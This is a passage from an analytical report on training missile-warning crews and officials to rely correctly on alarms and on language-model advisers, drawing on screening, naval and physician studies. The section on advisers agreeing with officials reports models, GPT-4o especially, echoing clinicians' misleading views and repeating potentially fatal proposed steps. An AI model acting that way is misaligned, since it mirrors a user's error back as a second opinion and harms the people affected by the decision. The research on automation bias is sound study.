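Neither experiment measured how often trainees rejected a correct diagnosis, the error that exposure to failures might increase. In Reichenbach's experiment, one early failure lowered students' trust for the rest of a two-hour session, although the aid was right the next 20 times. But those students also opened more of the relevant readings (97% against 92%) and took no longer to decide. Exposure can improve discrimination if it makes people look at more evidence, but if it only makes them doubt the aid, it moves the threshold. The extra checking suggests that exposure did more than make the students doubt the aid. However, they experienced the failure and took the test on the same day, so the experiments cannot show whether the habit would last through months of quiet shifts.

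### Planting targets in live work

Airports have tried for decades to solve a similar problem, because real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one. In a technique called threat image projection, software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the software inserted the item. If it did not, staff search the bag.

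Planting raises the apparent base rate, and the laboratory evidence on its effects is fairly consistent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe's group that put ten bursts of 40 bags into a run of 1,000. Half the bags in a burst contained a weapon, compared with only 2% of the other bags, and observers learned after each bag in a burst whether they had been right. The bursts stopped observers from missing more of the rare weapons but caused more false alarms, so discrimination stayed about the same. Later studies of airport screeners and of cytologists, who look for cancer cells, found that bursts also improved discrimination.

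The disagreement may arise because rarity affects how people search as well as raising their threshold for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare. Planting targets could reverse both effects. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, whereas looking at more of the image gives the observer more evidence.

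Chen and Howe tested planting targets in a simulated version of breast screening. In the usual procedure, two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. In the planting procedure, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Observers knew that images were planted and why. With easily recognised letters as targets, they found more targets, and there was weak evidence of better discrimination. With blurred discs that looked more like tumours, they again found more, but false alarms almost tripled and discrimination did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

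The planted targets also have to resemble the real ones. In another of the Wolfe experiments, people searching for rare tools did better if a different tool appeared often. Showing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. If this also holds for missile warning, regular practice with mass raids may not keep a crew alert to a single doubtful track off the coast.

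*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest field study. It covers 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item in a covert test.

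The study shows that planted images measure something real, but not that planting them improves screeners, since every screener saw them. It also has no count of false alarms. The score on planted images counts only detections, so a screener who reported every bag would have a perfect score. For all other bags, the system gave only the total that screeners stopped. Many of those bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics, so a stop is not necessarily an error.

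Tests can also be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of planted images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible artifacts or showed an unrealistic situation. People who can recognise a test by such flaws may practise spotting them instead of the threats.

### Teaching crews what harmless events look like

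The best evidence that training can improve discrimination comes from an experiment by Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, which divided 60 novices into three groups. Each group sorted 196 X-ray images of single objects into categories and learned after each one whether they were right. One group saw only prohibited items, another saw only permitted items, and the third saw equal numbers of both. Everyone then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a prohibited item that nobody had seen in training.

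| Trained on | Threats found | Safe bags wrongly called dangerous | Discrimination (d′) | All bags judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 | 68% |
| Harmless items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 | 74% |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 | 76% |

People trained on only one kind of item were biased towards the answer they had practised. Those who had seen only threats called too many bags dangerous, even though they were told to treat anything unfamiliar as safe. Those who had seen only harmless items missed the most threats, even though they were told to treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous. Training on both produced half as many false alarms as threat-only training, and the small difference in threats found was not statistically significant. Learning about harmless objects made the two kinds of item easier to tell apart, which corresponds to moving the two curves further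 apart in the made-up missile display.

This matters for warning crews because they cannot train on a real attack, and an enemy may attack in a way no script writer expected. Harmless events are plentiful and well recorded. A crew that knows exactly how a decaying rocket body, a Soviet test launch or sunlight on high cloud appears on each sensor can notice that an event is none of these, even if it does not match any simulated attack. Recordings of the moon echoes that engineers kept out of the BMEWS computers could have been used in a simulator to teach crews to recognize another harmless event.

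Later experiments in the same paper showed the limits of this result. When the researchers packed the bags so that objects overlapped, novices found only about 40% of threats, compared with 67% in ordinary bags. With an enhanced version of the training, novices found 81% of threats in ordinary bags, compared with 74% after practice alone, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. In the cluttered bags, the difference was smaller, at 44% against 41%. Paying people up to £4 extra for accuracy made no difference, which suggests that the novices lacked knowledge more than effort.

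### The Navy's programme after Vincennes

The shootdown of an Iranian airliner by USS Vincennes led the Office of Naval Research to sponsor a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Johnston and Paris, both Navy training researchers, trace the programme to that incident and the earlier attack on USS Stark. One crew had fired on a harmless aircraft and the other had been hit by a hostile one, so there was reason to address both errors from the beginning.

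Three methods reportedly improved performance in experiments. In stress-exposure training, people learn how pressure affects them and how to cope with it, then practise while instructors gradually add noise, workload and time limits. Team-leader training teaches leaders to run briefings and debriefings in which the team examines its own mistakes. Critical-thinking training deals most directly with the scenario fulfilment that Fogarty suspected on Vincennes.

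*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes the critical-thinking method. Officers learn to build a story that explains the evidence, test it against conflicting evidence, judge how plausible its assumptions are, and plan for the chance that it is wrong. In one exercise, the instructor says that an infallible crystal ball has shown the officer's assessment to be false, and the officer must find another explanation for the same evidence. Officers also learn to act at once if delay is too dangerous, a mistake would do little harm, or the situation is routine.

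On Vincennes, such an officer might have asked what else could explain a report of a descending aircraft. One possibility was that the report was wrong, which the officer could have checked in seconds on the altitude readout. The exercise works equally well on an officer who has decided that a track is harmless. But an instructor who always used the crystal ball against the attack hypothesis would teach crews to dismiss warnings.

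Two sets of experiments suggest that the method does more than make people doubtful. *The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* compared people who did scenario exercises with and without the instruction. In a simplified setting, the instruction improved decisions in both training and the test. In a high-fidelity simulator, it improved them mainly on problems that trainees had not practised, which is the kind of gain a warning crew needs. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested a version for the Army and found that it did not lower officers' confidence in their assessments or make them oversensitive to new information.

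The Army result is encouraging because a training course that only raised people's threshold should have made them less willing to commit themselves. The evidence is still indirect, since none of these studies counted both kinds of error by a warning crew. "Better decisions" in a tactical scenario can mean fewer missed attackers, fewer attacks on neutral aircraft or a better plan. People who developed the methods also ran many of the tests.

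*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes the last phase of the Navy's TADMUS programme, which combined training with computer displays designed to support decisions. That was a sensible response to the Vincennes incident, because a display of the rate of climb would have helped every crew tell threatening aircraft from harmless ones, including crews that had forgotten their training.

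### Telling crews the odds, and telling them afterwards

Commanders could tell crews how often alarms are true. This is easy, and it could correct an officer who assumes that a reliable sensor's alarms are usually true. But crews would also need a rule for responding, such as checking every alarm however unlikely it is to be real. Most of the subjects in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If crews did the same after learning that none of 1979's 78 possible threats was real, they would ignore the next one.

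Explaining why a warning system makes mistakes can also lead crews to trust it too much. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless they were told why it might err. The explanation restored their trust even when that trust was unwarranted. An officer who learns that a satellite sometimes reports sunlight as a missile may feel that he understands the satellite and stop worrying about its other faults.

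In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested a more specific kind of instruction in a simulated flight task. Training people about automation bias reduced the number who followed a computer's wrong instructions, but not the number who overlooked a problem because the computer had not reported it. Bahner and colleagues found something similar when they only warned students that the aid might miss a fault. In a warning centre, a lecture might therefore do more to prevent overreaction to a false alarm than complacency when the display shows no threat.

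Feedback after each case can teach people where to set their threshold, provided it covers both misses and false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down. It reports that only bursts with feedback in which targets were common increased detection, and that they also increased false alarms.

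Chen and Howe gave feedback only on the planted images, all of which contained a target. Observers could therefore learn that they had missed a target, but never that they had raised a false alarm. This may help to explain why their false alarms rose so much. Live duty in a warning centre has the opposite bias. Officers soon find out when they have taken a harmless event too seriously, because no missile arrives, but no attack has occurred to show them that they had dismissed a real warning. They can learn from both kinds of error only in simulator debriefings.

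### Second opinions and assigned dissent

Crew members can also check one another's judgments. Suppose that each of three officers misses 10% of attacks and wrongly believes 10% of false alarms. If they judge independently and the majority decides, both error rates fall to about 2.8%. The crew distinguishes attacks from false alarms better because it combines three readings of the evidence. If all three officers make the same mistakes, the rates stay at 10%.

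With only two officers, the crew's error rates depend on how disagreements are settled. If each officer independently misses 10% of attacks and believes 10% of false alarms, a crew in which either officer can declare an attack will miss 1% of attacks but believe 19% of false alarms. Requiring both to agree raises missed attacks to 19% and lowers believed false alarms to 1%. If the commander sets no rule, the crew's threshold for declaring an attack depends on how the officers happen to resolve each disagreement.

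The two people in a pair seldom err independently. According to Chen and Howe, Wolfe's group found double reading particularly ineffective against missed rare targets, because when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. In Skitka and Mosier's experiment, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook a problem that the computer had not reported, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Both crew members had the same computer in front of them, and each may have assumed that the other was checking.

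Crew members should be less likely to make the same errors if they first assess an alarm independently. Each officer could record "harmless", "unsure" or "attack" before hearing the others, and a site operator could report the radar return before learning what the satellites had detected. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a warning crew. Withholding all the satellite information has a drawback, because an operator who knows where the satellites saw a launch can look in the right part of the sky. Headquarters might therefore share the position and time but not its level of confidence.

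Another approach assigns one member to argue against the crew's current reading. If the crew thinks the display is false, the dissenter must make the best case that it is real. A member who always doubted attacks would raise the crew's threshold for judging an attack real and increase misses. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than someone playing devil's advocate, so the assigned role may be a weak substitute. It would still be useful if the dissenter had to name one check that could prove the crew wrong, and somebody then made that check. The crew would have time for little more, with perhaps three minutes available.

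### Scoring that cannot reward a single answer

A crew scored only on simulated attacks gets full marks by always declaring an attack. If half the cases are harmless anomalies, that habit scores 50%, the same as declaring every case harmless. A one-sided score would also have been misleading in the baggage experiment, where the course that showed trainees only threats ranked first of three on threats found but last on all bags.

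Evaluators should record missed attacks and believed false alarms separately, because a single percentage doesn't show whether a crew is complacent or overreacts. Two crews that each judge 80% of cases correctly may need opposite training. One may miss 40% of attacks and believe no false alarms, while the other misses no attacks and believes 40% of false alarms.

A session in which half the cases are attacks rewards a threshold that would be far too low on a quiet night, as the earlier worked example showed. But making attacks as rare in the simulator as they are in life is impractical, because even at one attack in 100 cases, a crew would have to work through 3,000 cases to see 30 attacks.

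One solution is to score the officer's stated probability of an attack, which also suits crews who already report "no", "medium" or "high" confidence. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none), so lower scores are better. In a session split evenly between attacks and harmless events, an officer who is always certain of an attack averages 0.5, one who always says 50% averages 0.25, and one who says 90% for every attack and 10% for every harmless event averages 0.01.

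An instructor who knows how often attacks occur in the simulator can work out from an officer's stated probability how strong the officer thinks the evidence is. If half the scenarios are attacks and the officer puts the chance of attack at 90%, the officer is treating the evidence as nine times as likely in an attack as otherwise. On a day when the chance of attack beforehand was one in a million, the same evidence would raise it to only about nine in a million. Instructors could present the same track twice, once in a calm week and once in a crisis, and check that the officer judges the evidence equally strong both times but gives a different probability of attack. This training is still a proposal for warning crews, and no trials of it have been published.

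Reliable scores also need many cases. At the European airport, it took on average about 125 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression of who is better. It took 481 to reach 0.9, the level that Buser and colleagues ideally recommend for decisions about individuals. A warning crew with four simulated attacks a month would need more than two and a half years to reach 125 cases and ten years to reach 481. The numbers would differ for another task, but a yearly check with a handful of scenarios is probably a poor measure of which of two qualified crews judges evidence better.

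### When every attack is a drill

Those ten years of practice may also teach a crew that an attack display means a drill. At four simulated attacks a month, the crew sees 480 drills and perhaps no real attack. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened in a series of trials, gives a 1 in 482 chance that the next display is real.

That estimate would not be unreasonable, and may even be too high. But a crew that recognises a drill may follow the procedure without looking at the evidence. Buser and colleagues warn of a similar problem at airports, where screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume that a bag is safe as soon as the system indicates that nothing was planted. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects as well.

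The airport results nevertheless weigh against the strongest version of this worry. The screeners in the covert tests had seen an average of about 1,070 planted images each in the periods analysed, and they still found most of the real items. This was easier for them because reporting a suspicion requires only the press of a button and a few minutes' delay, and because planted images appeared during the same work as the covert tests. By contrast, a warning officer who practises in a simulator may connect attacks with the simulator room and harmless tracks with the live console.

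Planting simulated attacks on the live console would remove that cue, but it would also make confirmed alarms far less reliable. In the earlier worked example, satellites and radar together wrongly confirmed an attack about once in 128 years. Four realistic drills a month would add 48 false confirmations a year, because a good simulation has to look like an attack on both sensors and so acts as a deliberate shared fault. In the crisis version of the example, the chance that a confirmed alarm was real would fall from 98% to about 0.7%.

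Labelling the drills could restore the value of the alarm. At an airport this works because the screener sees the label only after responding, and the bag is still there to check. A missile crew would need the label within minutes, before anyone started engines, and would then depend on whoever controlled it. If a fault marked a real attack as a drill, the crew would have been trained to stand down. Commanders could also suspend drills in a crisis, but only if they recognised the crisis in time.

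Planting would be safer if it tested only the sensor operators, who don't decide how to respond. Headquarters could occasionally send a sensor site a doubtful track, tell the officers at the command posts that it was planted, and see whether the site operator noticed it and reported it accurately. This would test the part of the job most like baggage search, where rare targets are easiest to overlook. Crews could practise the decision at headquarters separately, in a simulator that mixed attacks, test launches and equipment faults.

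### From students and screeners to warning crews

Some of these findings should apply to warning crews better than others. The shift in threshold when targets become rarer or more common probably occurs in warning crews too, since it has appeared in students, cytologists and airport screeners and is a sensible response to a changed base rate. The review of automation research also found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, so experience alone does not prevent them.

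The size of the gain from any training method is much less certain. The students who supervised the spacecraft met 14 faults in 100 minutes, whereas a crew in 1979 might have dealt with one possible threat in 23 days. A student remembers being fooled by the aid an hour earlier, but an officer has to remember it on a night shift months later, when colleagues have left and nothing has happened since. The students also had secondary tasks, which made it harder to check the aid and may have exaggerated the benefit of reminding them to do so.

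Real threats are rare in both baggage screening and missile warning, but a screener searches a still picture for an object, while a warning officer compares reports that arrive at different times from different sensors. Learning to recognise harmless events probably transfers, especially to operators at radar sites. Skill in finding a hidden knife does not help an officer decide whether two computers share a fault. The critical-thinking experiments come closer to that decision, because their participants had to explain conflicting reports, and the Army tested its version on officers.

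A direct test would not be difficult to design. The Space Force could randomly assign some crews to simulator sessions in which the headquarters display sometimes misses real attacks and sometimes shows false ones, while other crews spend the same number of hours on standard scenarios. Several months later, evaluators could give all the crews the same unfamiliar mixture of attacks and harmless events and count how many attacks they missed and how many false alarms they believed. If the exposed crews made fewer errors of both kinds, the training would have improved their ability to tell attacks from harmless events. If they made fewer of one kind but more of the other, it would only have made them more or less willing to believe alarms.

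## Training officials to rely correctly on language-model advisers

Some officials who would act on a warning crew's report now also take advice from language models, which are programs that learn to write by training on large amounts of text. A *language-model adviser* provides summaries, assessments or recommendations, and the official makes the decision.

Officials, like warning crews, can become complacent or overreact. A language model's summary can lead to complacency if it wrongly describes missile movements as a routine exercise, or to overreaction if it wrongly calls them preparations for an attack. Officials may also have fewer clues to an error than the crews of June 1980, who saw numbers that didn't fit any pattern an attack would produce. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors are now often plausible but false output.

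### What officials use and how they learn to use it

More public information is available for the United States than for any other country. In December 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, opened GenAI.mil, a secure website that gives its staff commercial language models. It counted more than 1.6 million users in the first six months, who also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which use a model to carry out a series of steps. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says staff can choose between versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. It describes Gemini as cleared for sensitive unclassified material, so assessing secret warning data would need another system.

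Much of the use seems to be office work, such as drafting documents and searching for information. Planning is a newer use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a study of how language models behave in military decisions, reports that US agencies are exploring AI tools that speed up planning, draft courses of action and advise commanders. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes research in which language models quickly generate military options and play out simulated crises. Kahn and colleagues write that most military decision aids are still in development. One that is in use, the Maven Smart System, reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes during the war against Iran, compared with hours or days in the past. Maven is much more than a language model, since it combines image recognition, other machine learning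 and data from many sources. None of these accounts describes a language model judging a missile warning.

An article from Joint Base San Antonio says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to use the new tools every day. It also says that the tool reminds users to double-check its output and that the site offers online training. However, *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, published by the special-operations association SOAA, cites a December 2025 report in which users said they had received no training or guidance.

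The Marine Corps has since gone further. Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026) reports that every Marine must complete a 45-minute online course by 31 December 2026. The course consists of interview-style segments with experts, covers "responsible use considerations" and aims to build awareness rather than technical skill. More advanced courses are in development. The article does not mention any exercise that requires Marines to recognise a wrong answer. The Corps' AI lead told MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, that wider adoption of GenAI.mil would depend more on training and leadership than on the technology. This view treats training mainly as a way to increase use of the tool, but people who use it every day may still use it badly.

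Congress has also required some AI training, but on a different subject. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires the department to add the cybersecurity challenges of AI to its mandatory cybersecurity course by 18 December 2026. A soldier could learn from the course how an enemy might attack an AI system without learning how to judge the system's advice. The soldier might also wait years for the new material, because the U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Privacy and Cybersecurity Training Frequency* (2026) reduced the course to once every five years. Someone who took it in spring 2026, before any revision, might not see the new content until 2031.

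The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI. They should understand a system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements that fit the context and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not a treaty, and it sets no hours, exercises or pass mark, so a state could claim to have met it with very little training.

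Lauren Kahn, who worked on the West Point study, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that a person in front of a machine is not a safeguard in itself. She thinks armed forces could do better than most organisations by shaping how people use machines through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. Sometimes the right training teaches people to leave the machine alone. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the computer sets the angle of the aircraft more safely than they would. It would likewise be a mistake to train officials to doubt every answer.

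### Physicians who received planted errors

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which serving officials or officers took advice from a language model. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but they were judging pictures of aircraft with a simple recommendation. The closest evidence comes from physicians, who also weigh incomplete reports and make decisions with serious consequences.

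*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

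Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a scale that covered the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so.

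The trial shows that people with far more instruction than the Marines' course provides can still follow wrong advice. It had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show whether the 20 hours of training helped.

Long experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were simple categories. Fluent writing might make such errors more persuasive, but none of the studies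 the review identified had tested this directly.

Time pressure may also matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, though there were too few cases to be confident about either result.

There is better evidence that effort affects whether people correct an AI system's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An official who must request a file from another office to check a summary will probably check less often than one who can open it at once.

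### Two measures of reliance

A person's average score after receiving advice mixes the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that separate them. Both require the person to answer before seeing the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formal definitions, which in words are:

- *Adoption of right advice* is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong changes to the model's correct answer. The researchers call it relative AI reliance.
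- *Resistance to wrong advice* is the share of cases in which a person who was right keeps that answer when the model is wrong. The researchers call it relative self-reliance.

Ideally, both measures would be 100%. Both exclude cases in which the person and the model initially gave the same answer, because keeping that answer doesn't show whom the person trusts.

Suppose an official reads 100 reports of military movements and judges whether each describes a routine exercise or preparations for an attack. The official then sees the model's answer and may change their own. At first, both are right in 50 cases and both are wrong in 8, and the official always keeps an answer the model agrees with. In 30 cases the official is wrong and the model is right, and the official switches to the right answer in 24 of them (80%). In the remaining 12 the official is right and the model is wrong, and the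 official keeps the right answer in 6 (50%).

The table compares this official with four others who start with the same answers and receive the same advice.

| | Adopts right advice | Resists wrong advice | Final answers that match the model's | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official in the example | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 88% | 80% |
| Judges every disagreement correctly | 30 of 30 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 88% | 92% |
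| Judges disagreements badly | 18 of 30 (60%) | 0 of 12 (0%) | 88% | 68% |
| Always follows the model | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0 of 12 (0%) | 100% | 80% |
| Ignores the model | 0 of 30 (0%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 58% | 62% |

Overall agreement, the share of final answers that match the model's, is 88% for the best judge, the worst judge and the official in the example. An office that monitored only agreement could not tell them apart. The official's improvement in accuracy from 62% to 80% does not show successful teamwork either, because simply copying the model would have given the same result.

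For warning and crisis work, the two measures also need to be split by the direction of the error. Suppose 8 of the 12 wrong answers were false alarms and 4 were false all-clears, and the official resisted 6 of the false alarms but none of the false all-clears. Resistance would still be 50%, even though the official accepted every false all-clear.

Twelve cases are also too few to judge one official reliably. If the official succeeds in 6 of the 12, their true rate of resistance could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

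### Citations can make a wrong answer convincing

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages its answer is based on. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own answers.

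The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Their rate of adopting right advice was 64.3% and their rate of resisting wrong advice was 64.6%, so they were not following the system blindly. The pattern changed when Chanda and colleagues separated the cases by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported the answer.

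| | A passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

An apparently supportive passage made physicians more willing to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, which in the terms of the earlier missile display means it lowered their threshold for believing the system. That was reasonable on average, because the system was right about 93% of the time when most physicians who rated a question saw support, and about 66% of the time when they did not. But a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without proving the claim, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. An official could make the same mistake by opening a cited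 cable, seeing that it mentions the right brigade and reading no further.

This finding has several limitations. Physicians abandoned a right answer for a wrong one that seemed supported in only 15 cases. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so some who already believed it may have read them generously. No group received answers without citations, and no group reconsidered its answers without help. The physicians also answered exam-style questions rather than treating patients. The table shows that perceived support was associated with deference, but a trial that varies the citations would be needed to establish whether perceived support causes deference.

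### Visible reasoning and stated confidence

Some models show the steps they took, including searches and calculations. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared a model that used tools with the same model without them on 315 difficult cases with images. They preferred the tool-using model's reasoning in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines, but that model's answers were right in only 35% of cases.

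When ranking the final answers of three models, the physicians put the tool-using model first in about 95% of the cases where it was right and in 24% of those where it was wrong, so their preference depended partly on whether its answer was right. Yan and colleagues count the 24% as over-reliance. That is too strong, because a physician can rank a wrong answer first if the other two seem worse, and nobody had to act on a ranking. The tool-using model was also more accurate than the others, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of seeing its steps from the effect of better answers.

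Earlier research gives little reason to expect explanations to protect people from errors. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a study in which explanations affected whether people adopted right advice but had no significant effect on whether they resisted wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

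A warning about a particular answer may help more than an explanation of how the model reached it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged scores from three language models from different families. Physicians with this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

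Physicians in the trial received both pieces of information together, so it cannot show which one helped. The case rating seems the more likely cause, because a general accuracy figure does not indicate which of six answers to doubt. The ratings may also have looked better than they would be in practice, because the researchers had inserted the errors and the three rating models were unlikely to make the same ones. All three models could give a green light to a real mistake that came from a misleading source or from something most models learned wrongly.

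### When the adviser agrees with the official

A language model can also repeat the official's own view. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult medical cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then again after receiving a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, with an instruction to do its own analysis. Some of the clinicians' notes were expert, and others left out the correct diagnosis.

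Expert notes raised the share of cases in which models listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, partly because the notes contained that diagnosis. Misleading notes lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and not at all for one setting of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the proposed steps that medical experts had judged potentially fatal.

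Everett, Bunning and colleagues observed the same tendency with real clinicians. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 clinicians used a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first and 48% of the time when it had already received the clinician's answers.

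An official who writes "this looks like preparation for an attack, what do you think?" may therefore get their own view back and mistake it for a second opinion. The captain of USS Vincennes faced a similar problem, because the reports that the aircraft was descending may have come from the same belief they seemed to confirm. Lopez and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they stated in the prompt that the clinician was uncertain, three newer models recovered accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and still benefited from expert ones.

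### An exercise for officials

The crew-training methods can be adapted into an exercise that shows officials when they trust a language-model adviser too much and when they trust it too little. No published trial has tested the whole exercise, so each part rests on separate evidence.

An official might receive six short reports about a neighbouring state, including a description of satellite images, an embassy cable and a note on rail traffic. The official has to judge whether tank units are moving for an annual exercise or an attack.

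1. The official reads the reports and records a probability of attack and the main reason for it, where the model has no access to them.
2. The official sees the model's assessment, which the instructors generated beforehand from the six reports alone. It calls the movement an attack and cites the rail note.
3. The official names the claim on which the assessment most depends, opens the original report and says whether it proves the claim or only concerns the same subject. Here the rail note does mention tank transporters, but it says that they are returning to base.
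4. The official records a final probability.
5. In the debriefing, the instructor reveals the right answer, explains the model's mistake and shows the official's results so far.

The evidence for having people answer before they see the AI's advice is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first scored 82%, against 85% for those who saw the AI's analysis first, and the difference was not significant. Both groups beat clinicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%. On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The trial did not plant errors, so it mainly tested how people use advice that is usually good. Answering first may not improve the average decision, but it is needed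 to calculate either measure of reliance, and it keeps the official's opinion out of the model's analysis.

Instructors should tell officials how many errors were planted in the exercise, and give the best estimate of how often the real adviser errs on similar questions. Otherwise officials might expect the same error rate in their work. In a set of 40 cases, the model could be wrong in 12. Six of those errors should be false alarms and six false all-clears, because the students who practised with a failing aid improved mainly at catching the kind of failure they had met. Some wrong answers should come with a relevant but insufficient citation, like those that seem to have misled the physicians in the CORA study.

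Nobody seems to have tested whether practice with errors planted in a language model's answers improves how people rely on it months later. The two trials of physicians used planted errors to measure reliance, not to train people. Teachers have begun to try related exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application.

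Independent sources are the closest equivalent to a second type of sensor. The passages a model cites are useful, but the model chose them, so they can all support one mistaken reading. The officers of 1979 went back to the sensor data behind the processed display. An official can similarly open the original reports, including those the model did not cite, or call someone with separate access to the facts. Podvig's worry about the call to NORAD applies here, because a colleague who has read only the same model's summary cannot confirm it. Exercises should therefore vary whether the colleague on the telephone has an independent source, so that officials learn to ask.

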